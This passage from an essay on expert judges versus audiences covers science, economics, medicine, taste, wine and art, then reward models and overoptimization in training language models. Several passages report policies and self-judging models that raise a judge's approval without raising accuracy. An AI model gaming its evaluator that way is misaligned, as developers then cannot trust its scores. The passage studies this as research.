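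Kuhn saw two advantages in this. Colleagues share standards, so a scientist can settle one problem and move on to the next without having to keep defending the basics to people who reject them. Scientists can also choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, whereas doctors and engineers often have to tackle a problem because it is urgent, even if the tools to solve it don't exist. Kuhn expected natural scientists to solve problems faster than social scientists, who often justify studying a topic, such as racial discrimination or the business cycle, by its importance to society.

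He also recognised a drawback, that a scientific community may ignore socially important problems it can't state in its own terms. But the community he described, though cut off from lay people, still tested its ideas against nature. Its detailed expectations made unexpected experimental results easier to notice, and enough of them could overturn the whole framework, whereas Babbitt had no comparable test for music.

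Kuhn's argument is about how fast a field solves its problems and doesn't address whether anyone else needs the solutions. A field can fail outsiders by publishing false findings, or by publishing true findings that don help the people who have to act on them, such as patients. Its work may also not interest the public, which is normal for most of science and does little harm by itself. People who complain that a discipline has lost touch often don't say which they mean.

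### Von Neumann's warning

John von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory and early computers as well as pure mathematics, was less confident about independence. In *The Mathematician* (1947), he argued that mathematical ideas originate in experience, but that the subject then develops separately from it, and mathematicians choose their problems and judge success mainly on aesthetic grounds. He wrote that a mathematician who gets stuck can turn to something else, while theoretical physicists have to resolve the contradictions that experiments reveal, so most of them work on the same one or two areas at any time.

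He thought this freedom became dangerous when a field had moved far from its empirical source, especially by the second or third generation of ideas only indirectly inspired by reality. Mathematicians might then follow "the line of least resistance" and split the field into many insignificant branches, until it became a mass of details. He wrote that new fields usually have a classical style and that a turn toward the baroque is the warning sign.

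Von Neumann thought a field could safely pursue beauty if neighbouring subjects still had closer ties to experience, or if people with exceptionally good taste guided it. Otherwise, the only remedy he saw was to reintroduce more or less directly empirical ideas.

An outsider could check the exception for neighbouring subjects. The exception for good taste is much harder to apply, because a field that had degenerated would presumably still admire its leaders' taste. Von Neumann also named no such field, saying that examples would be too technical, so readers have to trust his experience. The two cases he did name were differential geometry and group theory, which mathematicians developed as abstract subjects and which later proved very useful in physics. That took a decade for differential geometry and a century for group theory, so anyone judging group theory by its practical use during that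 century would have been wrong about it.

The danger he described is a loss of significance more than of truth, because a theorem in an overgrown branch of mathematics still has a proof. But he did not take even rigour entirely for granted. His own views on absolute mathematical truth changed three times during the early twentieth-century disputes over the foundations of mathematics.

### Economics and its neighbours

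Economists have similarly been accused of prizing mathematical technique over knowledge of the world. The best-known evidence is a survey that David Colander and Arjo Klamer published in 1987. They asked graduate students at six leading American economics departments what it took to succeed there. Colander repeated the survey for an article published in 2005.

| Students who called it very important | 1987 article | 2005 article |
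|---|---|---|
| Being good at solving problems | 65% | 51% |
| Excellence in mathematics | 57% | 30% |
| Interest and skill in empirical research | 16% | 30% |
| A thorough knowledge of the economy | 3% | 9% |

In the first survey, 68% of students called a thorough knowledge of the economy unimportant. The figure was still 51% in the second, although mathematics had lost much of its prestige and empirical research had gained some.

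The students' beliefs about what their profession rewards may be wrong. They also don't show that the resulting research was useless, since engineers also learn a great deal of mathematics and still build useful bridges.

In *Development, Geography, and Economic Theory* (1995), Paul Krugman defended formal models because economists who use them have to state every assumption and check that the conclusion follows, while those who argue in words can skip these steps. But he admitted that relying on models had also led the profession to neglect useful ideas. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists who studied poor countries had valuable ideas about economies of scale but couldn't express them in the models of the time, and their successors largely ignored the ideas until someone found a way to model them. Krugman compared this to the mapping of Africa. Early European maps showed inland rivers and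 towns that mapmakers knew from travellers' reports, some of which were accurate. As standards of evidence rose, mapmakers removed these features, and the interior stayed blank until explorers surveyed it.

The scientists Kuhn describes also set aside problems they can't yet solve. Krugman thought the gain in rigour was worth the temporary loss of knowledge, but that loss is easier to accept for people who don't need the missing knowledge.

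To find out whether other people use economists' work, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, counted citations between economics and sixteen other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. They reasoned that economists may cite each other out of fashion or to please a potential referee, whereas a psychologist has less reason to cite an economist without some interest in the work. Their measure is the share of citations that discipline $d$ gives to discipline $d'$ in year $t$:

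$$s^t_{dd'} = \sum_{j \in d} w^t_j \, s^t_{jd'},$$

where $s^t_{jd'}$ is the share for a single journal $j$ and $w^t_j$ is the journal's weight. A journal has more weight if the discipline's leading journals cite it more often. Suppose political science had only two journals. One has two-thirds of the weight and gives 1% of its citations to economics, and the other has one-third and gives 4%. The discipline's share would be 2%.

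The measure separates two things that critics tend to combine. The first is insularity, or how rarely economists cite work from other fields. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Étienne Ollion and the economist Yann Algan argued in 2015 that economics was especially insular. Angrist and colleagues agreed that economists were more insular than political scientists and sociologists, but found that psychologists were even more insular and anthropologists about as insular as economists. Economists had also become less insular over time.

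The other is influence, meaning how often outsiders cite economists, and it bears more directly on whether outsiders have a use for the work. Economists' influence has grown steadily since the 1990s in psychology, computer science, public health, operations research and medicine. Different fields also cite different parts of economics. Sociologists, for example, draw on research about labour markets, and marketing scholars draw on research about how firms compete.

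Empirical work accounts for much of the increase. After 1990, the share of citations in leading economics journals that went to empirical papers rose by roughly 20 percentage points, and most of the disciplines that have long drawn on economics also shifted toward citing empirical papers. This fits the change in students' answers between the two surveys, and economists' turn to better research designs may have contributed to the shift. Computer scientists are an exception, since their interest in economic theory is strong and growing. So part of what critics saw as formalism for its own sake also found users outside economics, much as group theory found users outside mathematics.

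Academics in other fields are only one audience for economics, however. The title *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* refers to a documentary that criticised economists for not seeing the 2008 financial crisis coming. The citation counts are good evidence against the claim that economists write only for each other, but they don't measure whether economists' advice helps the people it affects, such as families who lost their homes in the crisis.

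### The treatments that researchers test

It is easier to identify the people research should serve in medicine, because researchers can ask patients and their clinicians which treatments they want tested. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) did this for osteoarthritis of the knee in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*. They collected published and unpublished studies of its treatments, then held focus groups and sent a postal survey. Of the studies, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery. Of the 67 people who answered the survey, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement as the top priority for research and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

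With so few respondents, the 36% who ranked knee replacement first could easily be ten points too high, so interest in surgery may have roughly matched the amount of research on it. The mismatch is clearer outside drugs and surgery. Everything else made up about 15% of studies, but a fifth of respondents ranked education and advice alone first.

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) made a broader comparison in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*. They listed the treatments mentioned in research priorities that 14 British partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians had agreed on, for conditions ranging from asthma to schizophrenia. For comparison, they drew random samples of clinical trials that had registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruited patients in the UK. The figures below include corrections from an erratum they published later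 in 2015.

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities (126 treatments) | Non-commercial trials (1,069 treatments) | Commercial trials (798 treatments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapy, diet, social care, mixed treatments and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

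Companies naturally test the products they hope to sell. But the researchers in the middle column, who lacked that motive, still tested drugs about twice as often as patients and clinicians asked for such tests.

The true mismatch is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The last row includes priorities that named no treatment, such as finding a way to reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, which a drug might do. The partnerships also dealt with certain conditions, such as tinnitus, pressure ulcers and life after stroke, while the trials could concern any illness, including cancers for which drugs are a main treatment. Finally, the registry mostly lists clinical trials, and some of the patients' questions may need other kinds of research.

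Studies of a single illness avoid the second problem. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015) examined research on people who were on dialysis or close to needing it. Only about 20% of it addressed any of the ten questions that patients and their caregivers considered most important, and the share was similar in leading journals, trial registries and the grants of major funders. Not all research can reasonably be expected to address those ten questions, but four of them received almost no attention, which is harder to justify.

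Crowe and colleagues suggest two causes besides commerce. Patients seldom help to choose research questions, so researchers may never think of some questions. Drug trials are also easier to design and interpret than trials of physiotherapy or counselling, because a placebo pill is easier to make than placebo counselling. Kuhn regarded the freedom to choose solvable problems as a strength of science, but in medical research it may produce good answers to questions that patients did not ask.

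How funders choose projects seems to matter too. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. The health departments mostly chose the questions themselves and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. Many British researchers could have applied to either, so the difference probably has more to do with who chose the question than with what researchers were able to study.

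The medical research in these studies fell short on usefulness to patients, but the drug trials may still have reached correct conclusions, since even a perfectly accurate trial can be of little use to patients.

### How careful laboratories lose out

In psychology, the problem is whether published findings are true. Journals prefer positive results, which usually means results that pass a test of statistical significance. By convention, a result passes if data at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends largely on the number of participants.

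Suppose that a psychologist can test 1,000 people a year for ten years, that one in ten of her hypotheses is true, and that the true effects are small (0.2 standard deviations). Each year she could run either two studies of 500 people or ten of 100.

| Expected over ten years | Two large studies a year | Ten small studies a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power of each study | 61% | 17% |
| Real effects found | 1.2 | 1.7 |
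| False positives | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Publishable results | 2.1 | 6.2 |

The small studies give her three times as many publications and slightly more real discoveries, but nearly three-quarters of her findings are false. She needn't be cynical to work this way, because if she has learned from a successful supervisor that 100 people is a normal sample, she may never consider running larger studies.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath built a model of how such habits could spread without anyone intending it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, assume that nobody cheats. Their 100 simulated laboratories differ in effort $e$, which runs from 1 to 100 and represents the care a lab takes to avoid false positives. In the simplest version that lets effort change, every lab has a power $W$ of 0.8 and tests only new hypotheses. Each time step then goes as follows:

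1. Each lab starts a study with probability $h(e) = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$, so careful labs work more slowly.
2. The lab tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the lab gets a positive result with probability $W$. If it is false, the lab gets one anyway with probability $\alpha = W/(1 + (1-W)e)$, which is 5% at the starting effort of 75.
4. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each publication earns the lab one point.
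5. The model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It picks another ten at random, and the one with the most points founds a new lab that copies its methods, occasionally with a small random change.

The formulas give the output of a lab over 100 steps.

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
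| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In the simulation, a lab that makes the least possible effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so it is far more likely to found new labs. Over a million steps, effort fell and false discoveries came to dominate the literature. No lab had to change its methods for this to happen, because careless labs left more successors. In the language-model experiments, picking the answer the judge rated highest similarly raised approval much more than accuracy, without any training.

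In Smaldino and McElreath's model, requiring half of all studies to be replications, in which a lab repeats another's study, slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to its minimum. This happened even though the model made replication very attractive. Journals published every replication for half the credit of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. With enough replication, careful labs could earn more on average than careless ones, but the few careless labs that escaped detection had the highest scores of all. Only the top scorer in each group of ten founded a new lab, so those few scores mattered more than the average.

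The model also let each lab's replication rate evolve, but this part of the published result was wrong. Florian Kohrt rewrote the program from its written description before looking at the original code. He, Smaldino and colleagues reported in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) that the original program always used the starting replication rate instead of each lab's own. With the error fixed, labs first turned almost entirely to careless replications, which were easy to publish, then returned to new findings once effort had fallen so far that new findings brought greater rewards. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction that kept their conclusion. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake.

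The outcome depends heavily on the ban on negative results. If journals published every result for equal credit, the least careful lab would publish 1.6 papers for every one from a careful lab, instead of nearly 9, and that advantage would come entirely from speed. In a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino and two colleagues asked how common or prestigious negative results would have to become to slow the decline. More journals now accept negative results, partly through registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study before anyone collects the data.

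### Evidence from real laboratories

A model can show that such a process is possible, but not that it happened. Smaldino and McElreath offer some evidence that the pressure to publish has grown. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22. Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering research from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24% and showed no sign of improvement, although statisticians had been urging researchers to use larger samples since 1962.

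The model predicts that methods get worse, but statistical power stayed flat, so this evidence better supports the idea that methods persisted than that they declined. Selection may have cancelled out the statisticians' advice, or researchers may have kept doing what they had always done.

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the most direct test of psychology's published findings. They had repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was about half the original size.

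The other findings weren't necessarily all false. A replication can miss a real effect, and some of these differed from the originals in ways that may have mattered. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who criticised the project in 2016, pointed to a study that had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, whereas the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. But selective publication is a better explanation than such differences for why the original effects were so much larger on average, because a small study of a weak effect reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. Results that had passed the significance threshold comfortably also held up better, with 63% of replications succeeding when the original p-value was below 0.001.

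The project covered a single year of research, so it can't show whether psychology was getting worse. But it found that reviewers at leading journals had approved many findings that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Neglecting the public had little to do with this. About a quarter of the replications in social psychology succeeded, compared with half in cognitive psychology, even though social psychology's findings often reach newspapers and popular books.

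## When is a gap between judges and audience a sign of better judgment?

In Brown and Gifford's study, architects and lay people ranked the same buildings very differently, but the low correlation between their rankings doesn't show which group judged better. The architects may have learned to like what their teachers liked. They may also notice things that other people overlook. Philosophers argued for trained judges long before anyone measured such gaps.

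### Hume's critics and Mill's judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling in the observer, but he thought some people's feelings were a better guide than others'. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom, which explains both tastes.

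Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, notice small differences, are practiced in the art, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. He allowed for some variation, since a young man may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus without either being wrong.

John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). The better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who knows both clearly prefers, even though it brings more discontent. This test seems to favour professionals such as architects, who were all once lay people and so know both perspectives, as few lay people do.

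The usual objection is that the reasoning is circular. If good critics are those who recognise good works, and good works are those that good critics admire, any group whose members agree can declare themselves good critics. Mill's version also disqualifies most of the people who might disagree, because he thought that those who know both higher and lower pleasures and still choose the lower have usually lost their capacity for the higher.

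Hume answered that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. One can test a critic's delicacy with a hidden ingredient, or check for prejudice by hiding the artist's name. Such tests remove the circularity from claims about what a critic perceives, but not from claims about what is good. Finding the key confirmed that the men in the story could detect iron, but it didn't settle whether a hint of iron makes wine worse.

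He also appealed to the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris, so people can use lasting works to identify good critics. This test assumes that works last because each generation rediscovers their quality. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting offered a less flattering explanation for why works last.

### Whether familiarity reveals quality

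People often come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even when they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper, describes how Cutting tested it on Impressionist paintings. Adults tended to prefer the paintings that appeared most often in Cornell University's library books, although Cornell students recognised very few of them. Children aged six to nine, who had had less time to see the paintings, chose the more common painting of a pair 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

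Cutting then showed his students 51 pairs of paintings over 21 class meetings, for about two seconds per picture. They saw the rarer painting of each pair four times and the more common one once. At the end they chose the more common painting only 48% of the time, so less than ten seconds' exposure to each rare painting had apparently cancelled the advantage of fame.

All those paintings were by accomplished artists, though, so the extra viewings might have helped students see real merits. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment meant to separate the two explanations, using landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American whose work critics despise. If exposure increases liking regardless of quality, it should do so for both painters.

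*University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) describes a study in which 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks. The students then rated all 60 pictures on a 10-point scale, and a control group rated them after seeing each picture once.

| Average liking out of 10 | Control group | After repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade (48 paintings) | 5.80 | 4.92 |
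| Millais (12 paintings) | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Liking for Kinkade's paintings fell significantly with exposure, while the rise for Millais's was not statistically significant. Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They suggested, as a rough test, that art is bad if people like it less the more they see it.

The evidence for this is thin. As *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* points out, the team did not find a significant difference between how exposure affected people's liking for the good paintings and for the bad ones, and the control group had liked the Kinkades more. With only two painters, any other difference between them could also explain the result. For the follow-up, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan as another example of a bad painter, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. Excluding "bad" painters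 for that reason biases the sample toward painters who confirm the theory.

Later experiments suggest that neither Cutting's effect nor its reversal is dependable. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, showed 87 people 32 abstract paintings three times each, then had them rate those and 32 new ones. Average liking was 2.85 out of 5 for both sets. In another of Smith's experiments, three repetitions made paintings slightly less moving. These were short online sessions with different art, so they don't directly replicate either earlier study.

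### Wine tasted blind

Wine allows a cleaner comparison of trained and untrained judges, because people can rate it without knowing which wine they are drinking. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 American tastings. The 506 participants tried wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each one bad, okay, good or great. Neither they nor the people pouring knew which wine was in the glass. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

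When a wine cost ten times as much, untrained tasters rated it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while trained tasters rated it about seven points higher. The two groups clearly differed, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

Untrained drinkers who can taste the difference between two wines may not prefer the better one. Goldstein and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Roman Weil gave people three glasses of wine, two from the same bottle, and asked which was the odd one out. When the wines came from a celebrated vintage and a poor one, 41% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who answered correctly were about as likely to prefer the poor vintage as the good one.

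Price is also a doubtful measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. If critics help set prices, trained tasters who prefer expensive wine may only be agreeing with other trained tasters. It's unclear from the data whether training changed the tasters' preferences or attracted people who already had them.

Expert judges are not always consistent. Scott Alexander, in *Contra Everyone On Taste*, imagines a test in which blindfolded restaurant critics unknowingly receive the same dish several times, and inconsistent critics lose their jobs. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, ran almost the same test with wine. Each panel of expert judges received 30 wines, including three samples from one bottle. Only about 10% of judges scored the identical samples within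 a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

### Readers of AI writing

Lay and trained readers also differ over machine-written poetry and prose. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to distinguish poems by ChatGPT from poems by well-known poets. The non-experts were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspect that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. If so, Hume's practised critic should outgrow this preference.

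Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared the preferences of lay readers and readers trained in creative writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Trained writers and AI models imitated award-winning authors, and readers chose between the imitations without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI versions.

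The trained readers reversed their verdict when the prose changed, so simple prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain their first verdict. They were responding to something in the prose, but it is harder to say whether it was a real fault or a breach of writing-school fashion. Alexander argues that literary critics can get stuck in the current style, because if they attack every novel that departs from it, any departure soon seems jarring.

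### The worry about average taste

If trained judges sometimes recognize merit that ordinary audiences miss, a system tied to ordinary preferences will miss it too. Jun Li (2026) makes this case about image generators in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper. Developers filter training images by predicted beauty and then train the model on what present-day raters like. Li argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. Because early rejection has been a necessary condition for movements such as Impressionism and Cubism, a system that avoids rejection can't start one. Li doesn't think better reward models would fix this, and wants human collaborators to supply the constraints that a new style responds to.

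The historical claim is weaker than it looks. Li concedes that patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance, and limits the claim to movements that overturned an entrenched taste. But any such movement must have met resistance, so the rule is true almost by definition. The rule also gives little help in identifying which rejected work deserves attention, since most of the paintings that the 1863 jury turned away never became famous. The 1865 Salon jury accepted *Olympia*, but the public and the press attacked it. This example fits Li's worry about popular preference better than the comparison with the jury does.

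Averaging can suppress unusual work even without such a history. Suppose everyone rates one picture 6 out of 10, while 30% of people rate another 10 and the rest rate it 3. The second picture averages 5.1, so a system that maximises average ratings will always choose the first, even for the 30% who rated the second 10.

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request features that raters usually mark down, such as gloom, blur or clashing colours. Image generators then produced a picture from each version. A reward model given the rewritten caption should score the picture that fits it higher. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, did so only 38% of the time, while BLIP, an older program that matches images to text and has no preference training, did so 96.5% of the time. The language model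 that rewrote the captions also judged which picture fitted better, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters.

The reward model HPSv3 scored two pictures against a request for a barely visible bus in a dark, lonely street. The conventional picture got 14.56, and the one that matched the request got 11.89. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while ordinary pictures from Google's Nano Banana model averaged 12.1. The paintings are a less fair test, because such reward models train mainly on photographs and AI images.

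These results support part of Li's argument. Some reward models penalise unconventional images even when the user asks for them, and a generator trained partly on an earlier version of HPSv3 often ignored such requests. But the problem varied across models. PickScore, also trained on preferences, chose correctly 85% of the time, and Nano Banana followed unusual requests well while still making conventionally attractive pictures. The experiment also did not test originality, because following an instruction to make a picture gloomy is very different from inventing a style such as Impressionism.

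### Telling improvement from drift

A judge who disagrees with the audience might be judging better or just differently. The arguments and experiments above suggest four ways to tell which, though each can mislead.

**Outsiders come to agree after exposure or explanation.** If the judge sees something real, other people should begin to see it too. But they may also come to agree because they got used to the work, as Cutting's students apparently did, or because someone told them what to think. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an experiment in which tasters called the same wine "complex" and "balanced" when they believed it was a great wine, and "simple" and "unbalanced" when they believed it was a table wine. It also describes an online music market in which eight separate groups could see their own members' download counts. Different songs reached the top in different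 groups, although the songs that people liked best when choosing alone never did very badly. A fair test would therefore hide the experts' verdict, use several audiences that can't influence one another, and give work the experts dislike as much exposure as work they like.

**Independently trained judges agree.** The two men in Hume's story are more convincing because each detected part of the same object. Agreement is much weaker evidence of better judgment when judges share teachers or training data. A judge who can't repeat a verdict, like many of Hodgson's, also gives other judges little to agree with.

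A gap between judges and audience can be a sign of better judgment when the judges' standard predicts a fact that can be checked separately. In Hume's story, two men were mocked for tasting leather and iron in a barrel of wine, until the barrel was emptied and a key on a leather thong was found at the bottom. The fact must not depend on the judges. This rules out wine prices, which judges influence, and makes citations doubtful for the same reason. Confirmation may also take a very long time. Group theory, for example, was developed about a century before physicists used it.

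**Judges can foresee the audience's response.** Mill's judges have to know both of the pleasures they compare, so an expert who claims to see everything the public sees and more should be able to predict what the public will like. If the expert can't, that suggests they have lost touch with one of the two pleasures. A correct prediction is only weak evidence of better judgment, because a cynical advertiser could make it too.

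Here is how the architects and the self-judging mathematics model from Zhou's experiment fare:

| Test | Architects rating large buildings | Zhou's model judging its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders come round | Not tested | Not tested |
| Independent judges agree | Partly: architects agree closely, but students at two schools favoured different styles | Yes: judges from other companies also accepted more wrong answers |
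| Predicts something outside | Not tested | No: approval rose 22 points while accuracy stayed flat |
| Foresees the audience | No: predictions correlated 0.16 with lay ratings | Not tested |

The architects failed to predict lay ratings, which weakens their claim to see what the public sees and more, though it doesn't prove that their taste is worse. They may also have been judging the buildings on different qualities. Alexander separates immediate pleasure from novelty, craft and a work's place in an artistic conversation. By that distinction, an architect who rates a building highly for its originality isn't contradicting a passer-by who finds it ugly.

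Zhou's model passes the agreement test because the other judges made the same mistakes. Those mistakes were found only by checking against an answer key, which a short story doesn't have. For stories, developers would have to depend more on whether readers come to agree with the judge. This is risky if they also use that agreement as a reward, since a model could earn it by becoming more persuasive without writing any better.

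## Why does a closed group of judges move, and where does it settle?

A judge's verdicts can diverge from its audience's preferences even when the judge stays fixed, as happened with Wang's frozen judges when policies were trained for their approval. Researchers have built formal models of how far the two diverge, and of what happens when the judge changes too.

### A judge that stands still

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" judge, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then trained a policy to score highly with one of these learned judges and used the gold judge to measure how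 good its answers were.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the learned judge picks one. The gold score started at zero and followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

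$\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ quality peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Quality would return to its starting level at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger $d$ because each update builds on the last.

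The formulas are fitted to data rather than derived. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

They give two main reasons for the shape of the curves. Some of the judge's errors are plain noise, so training partly favors answers that the judge overrates by chance. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any rise in the judge's score reflects better answers. This noise slows progress but never reverses it. For quality to fall, the judge must also be wrong about unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

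Training against larger judges gave better results, while a larger policy began to get worse at about the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. Like stopping early, a KL penalty in this setup limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve its quality at a given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Its experiments used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

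Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a developer gains by collecting more comparisons. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The intuition is that the best of many random draws gets better as the number of draws grows, but the improvement becomes very slow. A judge can also pick well only among answers that its data carries some information about. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and learned judges of up to 4 billion. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, which multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For the smallest judge, a curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well as the law, and both fit far better than a straight line.

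The law also implies that doubling the number of comparisons justifies letting the policy move only about 0.7 further in KL. More human data therefore raises the limit on safe optimisation only slowly, at least when all the data comes from the starting model.

Training the judge on fresh data seems to help, but less with each round. Gao and colleagues predicted that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a newly trained judge for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using the gold judge to label the latest policy's answers each time. The gap between the learned judge and the gold judge shrank but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third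 round.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all the old labels and restarting the policy from the original model in every round. When they instead continued from the latest policy, as self-rewarding training normally does, a policy that had already gone wrong was hard to correct, even with a better judge.

### A judge that moves

In all these experiments, a fixed gold judge supplies the labels, but a closed group has no equivalent. A toy model with invented numbers shows why that matters.

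Imagine a scale for how ornate prose should be, with the audience's ideal at 0 and the judge's ideal at $j$. In each round the judge shifts by $s$ as it learns from its own verdicts. A share $c$ of its lessons comes from the audience and pulls it back toward 0:

$$j_{t+1} = (1-c)(j_t + s).$$

With $c = 0$, the judge moves by $s$ every round and drift grows without limit. With any larger $c$, the pull strengthens as the judge moves away, until it cancels the shift. The judge then settles at

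$$j^* = \frac{(1-c)\,s}{c}.$$

If the judge starts at 0 and $s = 0.1$, its distance from the audience grows as follows:

| Share of lessons from the audience | After 4 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 10.00 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.35 | 1.22 | 1.89 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Even a small share of outside lessons limits how far a judge drifts, and raising the share from 5% to 20% brings that limit almost five times closer to the audience. But after four rounds, the length of the longer 2024 experiment on self-judgment, a judge with no outside lessons looks almost the same as one with 5%, so we can't tell from a short experiment whether the drift will stop.

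The direction of the shifts also matters. If each shift of 0.1 were equally likely to go either way, most of the shifts would cancel, and after 100 rounds a judge with no outside lessons would typically be about 1 unit from the audience instead of 10 units.

The least realistic part of this model is that the judge shifts by the same amount every round. The shift might instead grow as the judge moves away, because the taste reinforces itself. Or it might shrink as the judge approaches some particular taste of its own. Biologists have a well-developed theory of the first case, and cognitive scientists have one of the second.

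### Runaway selection

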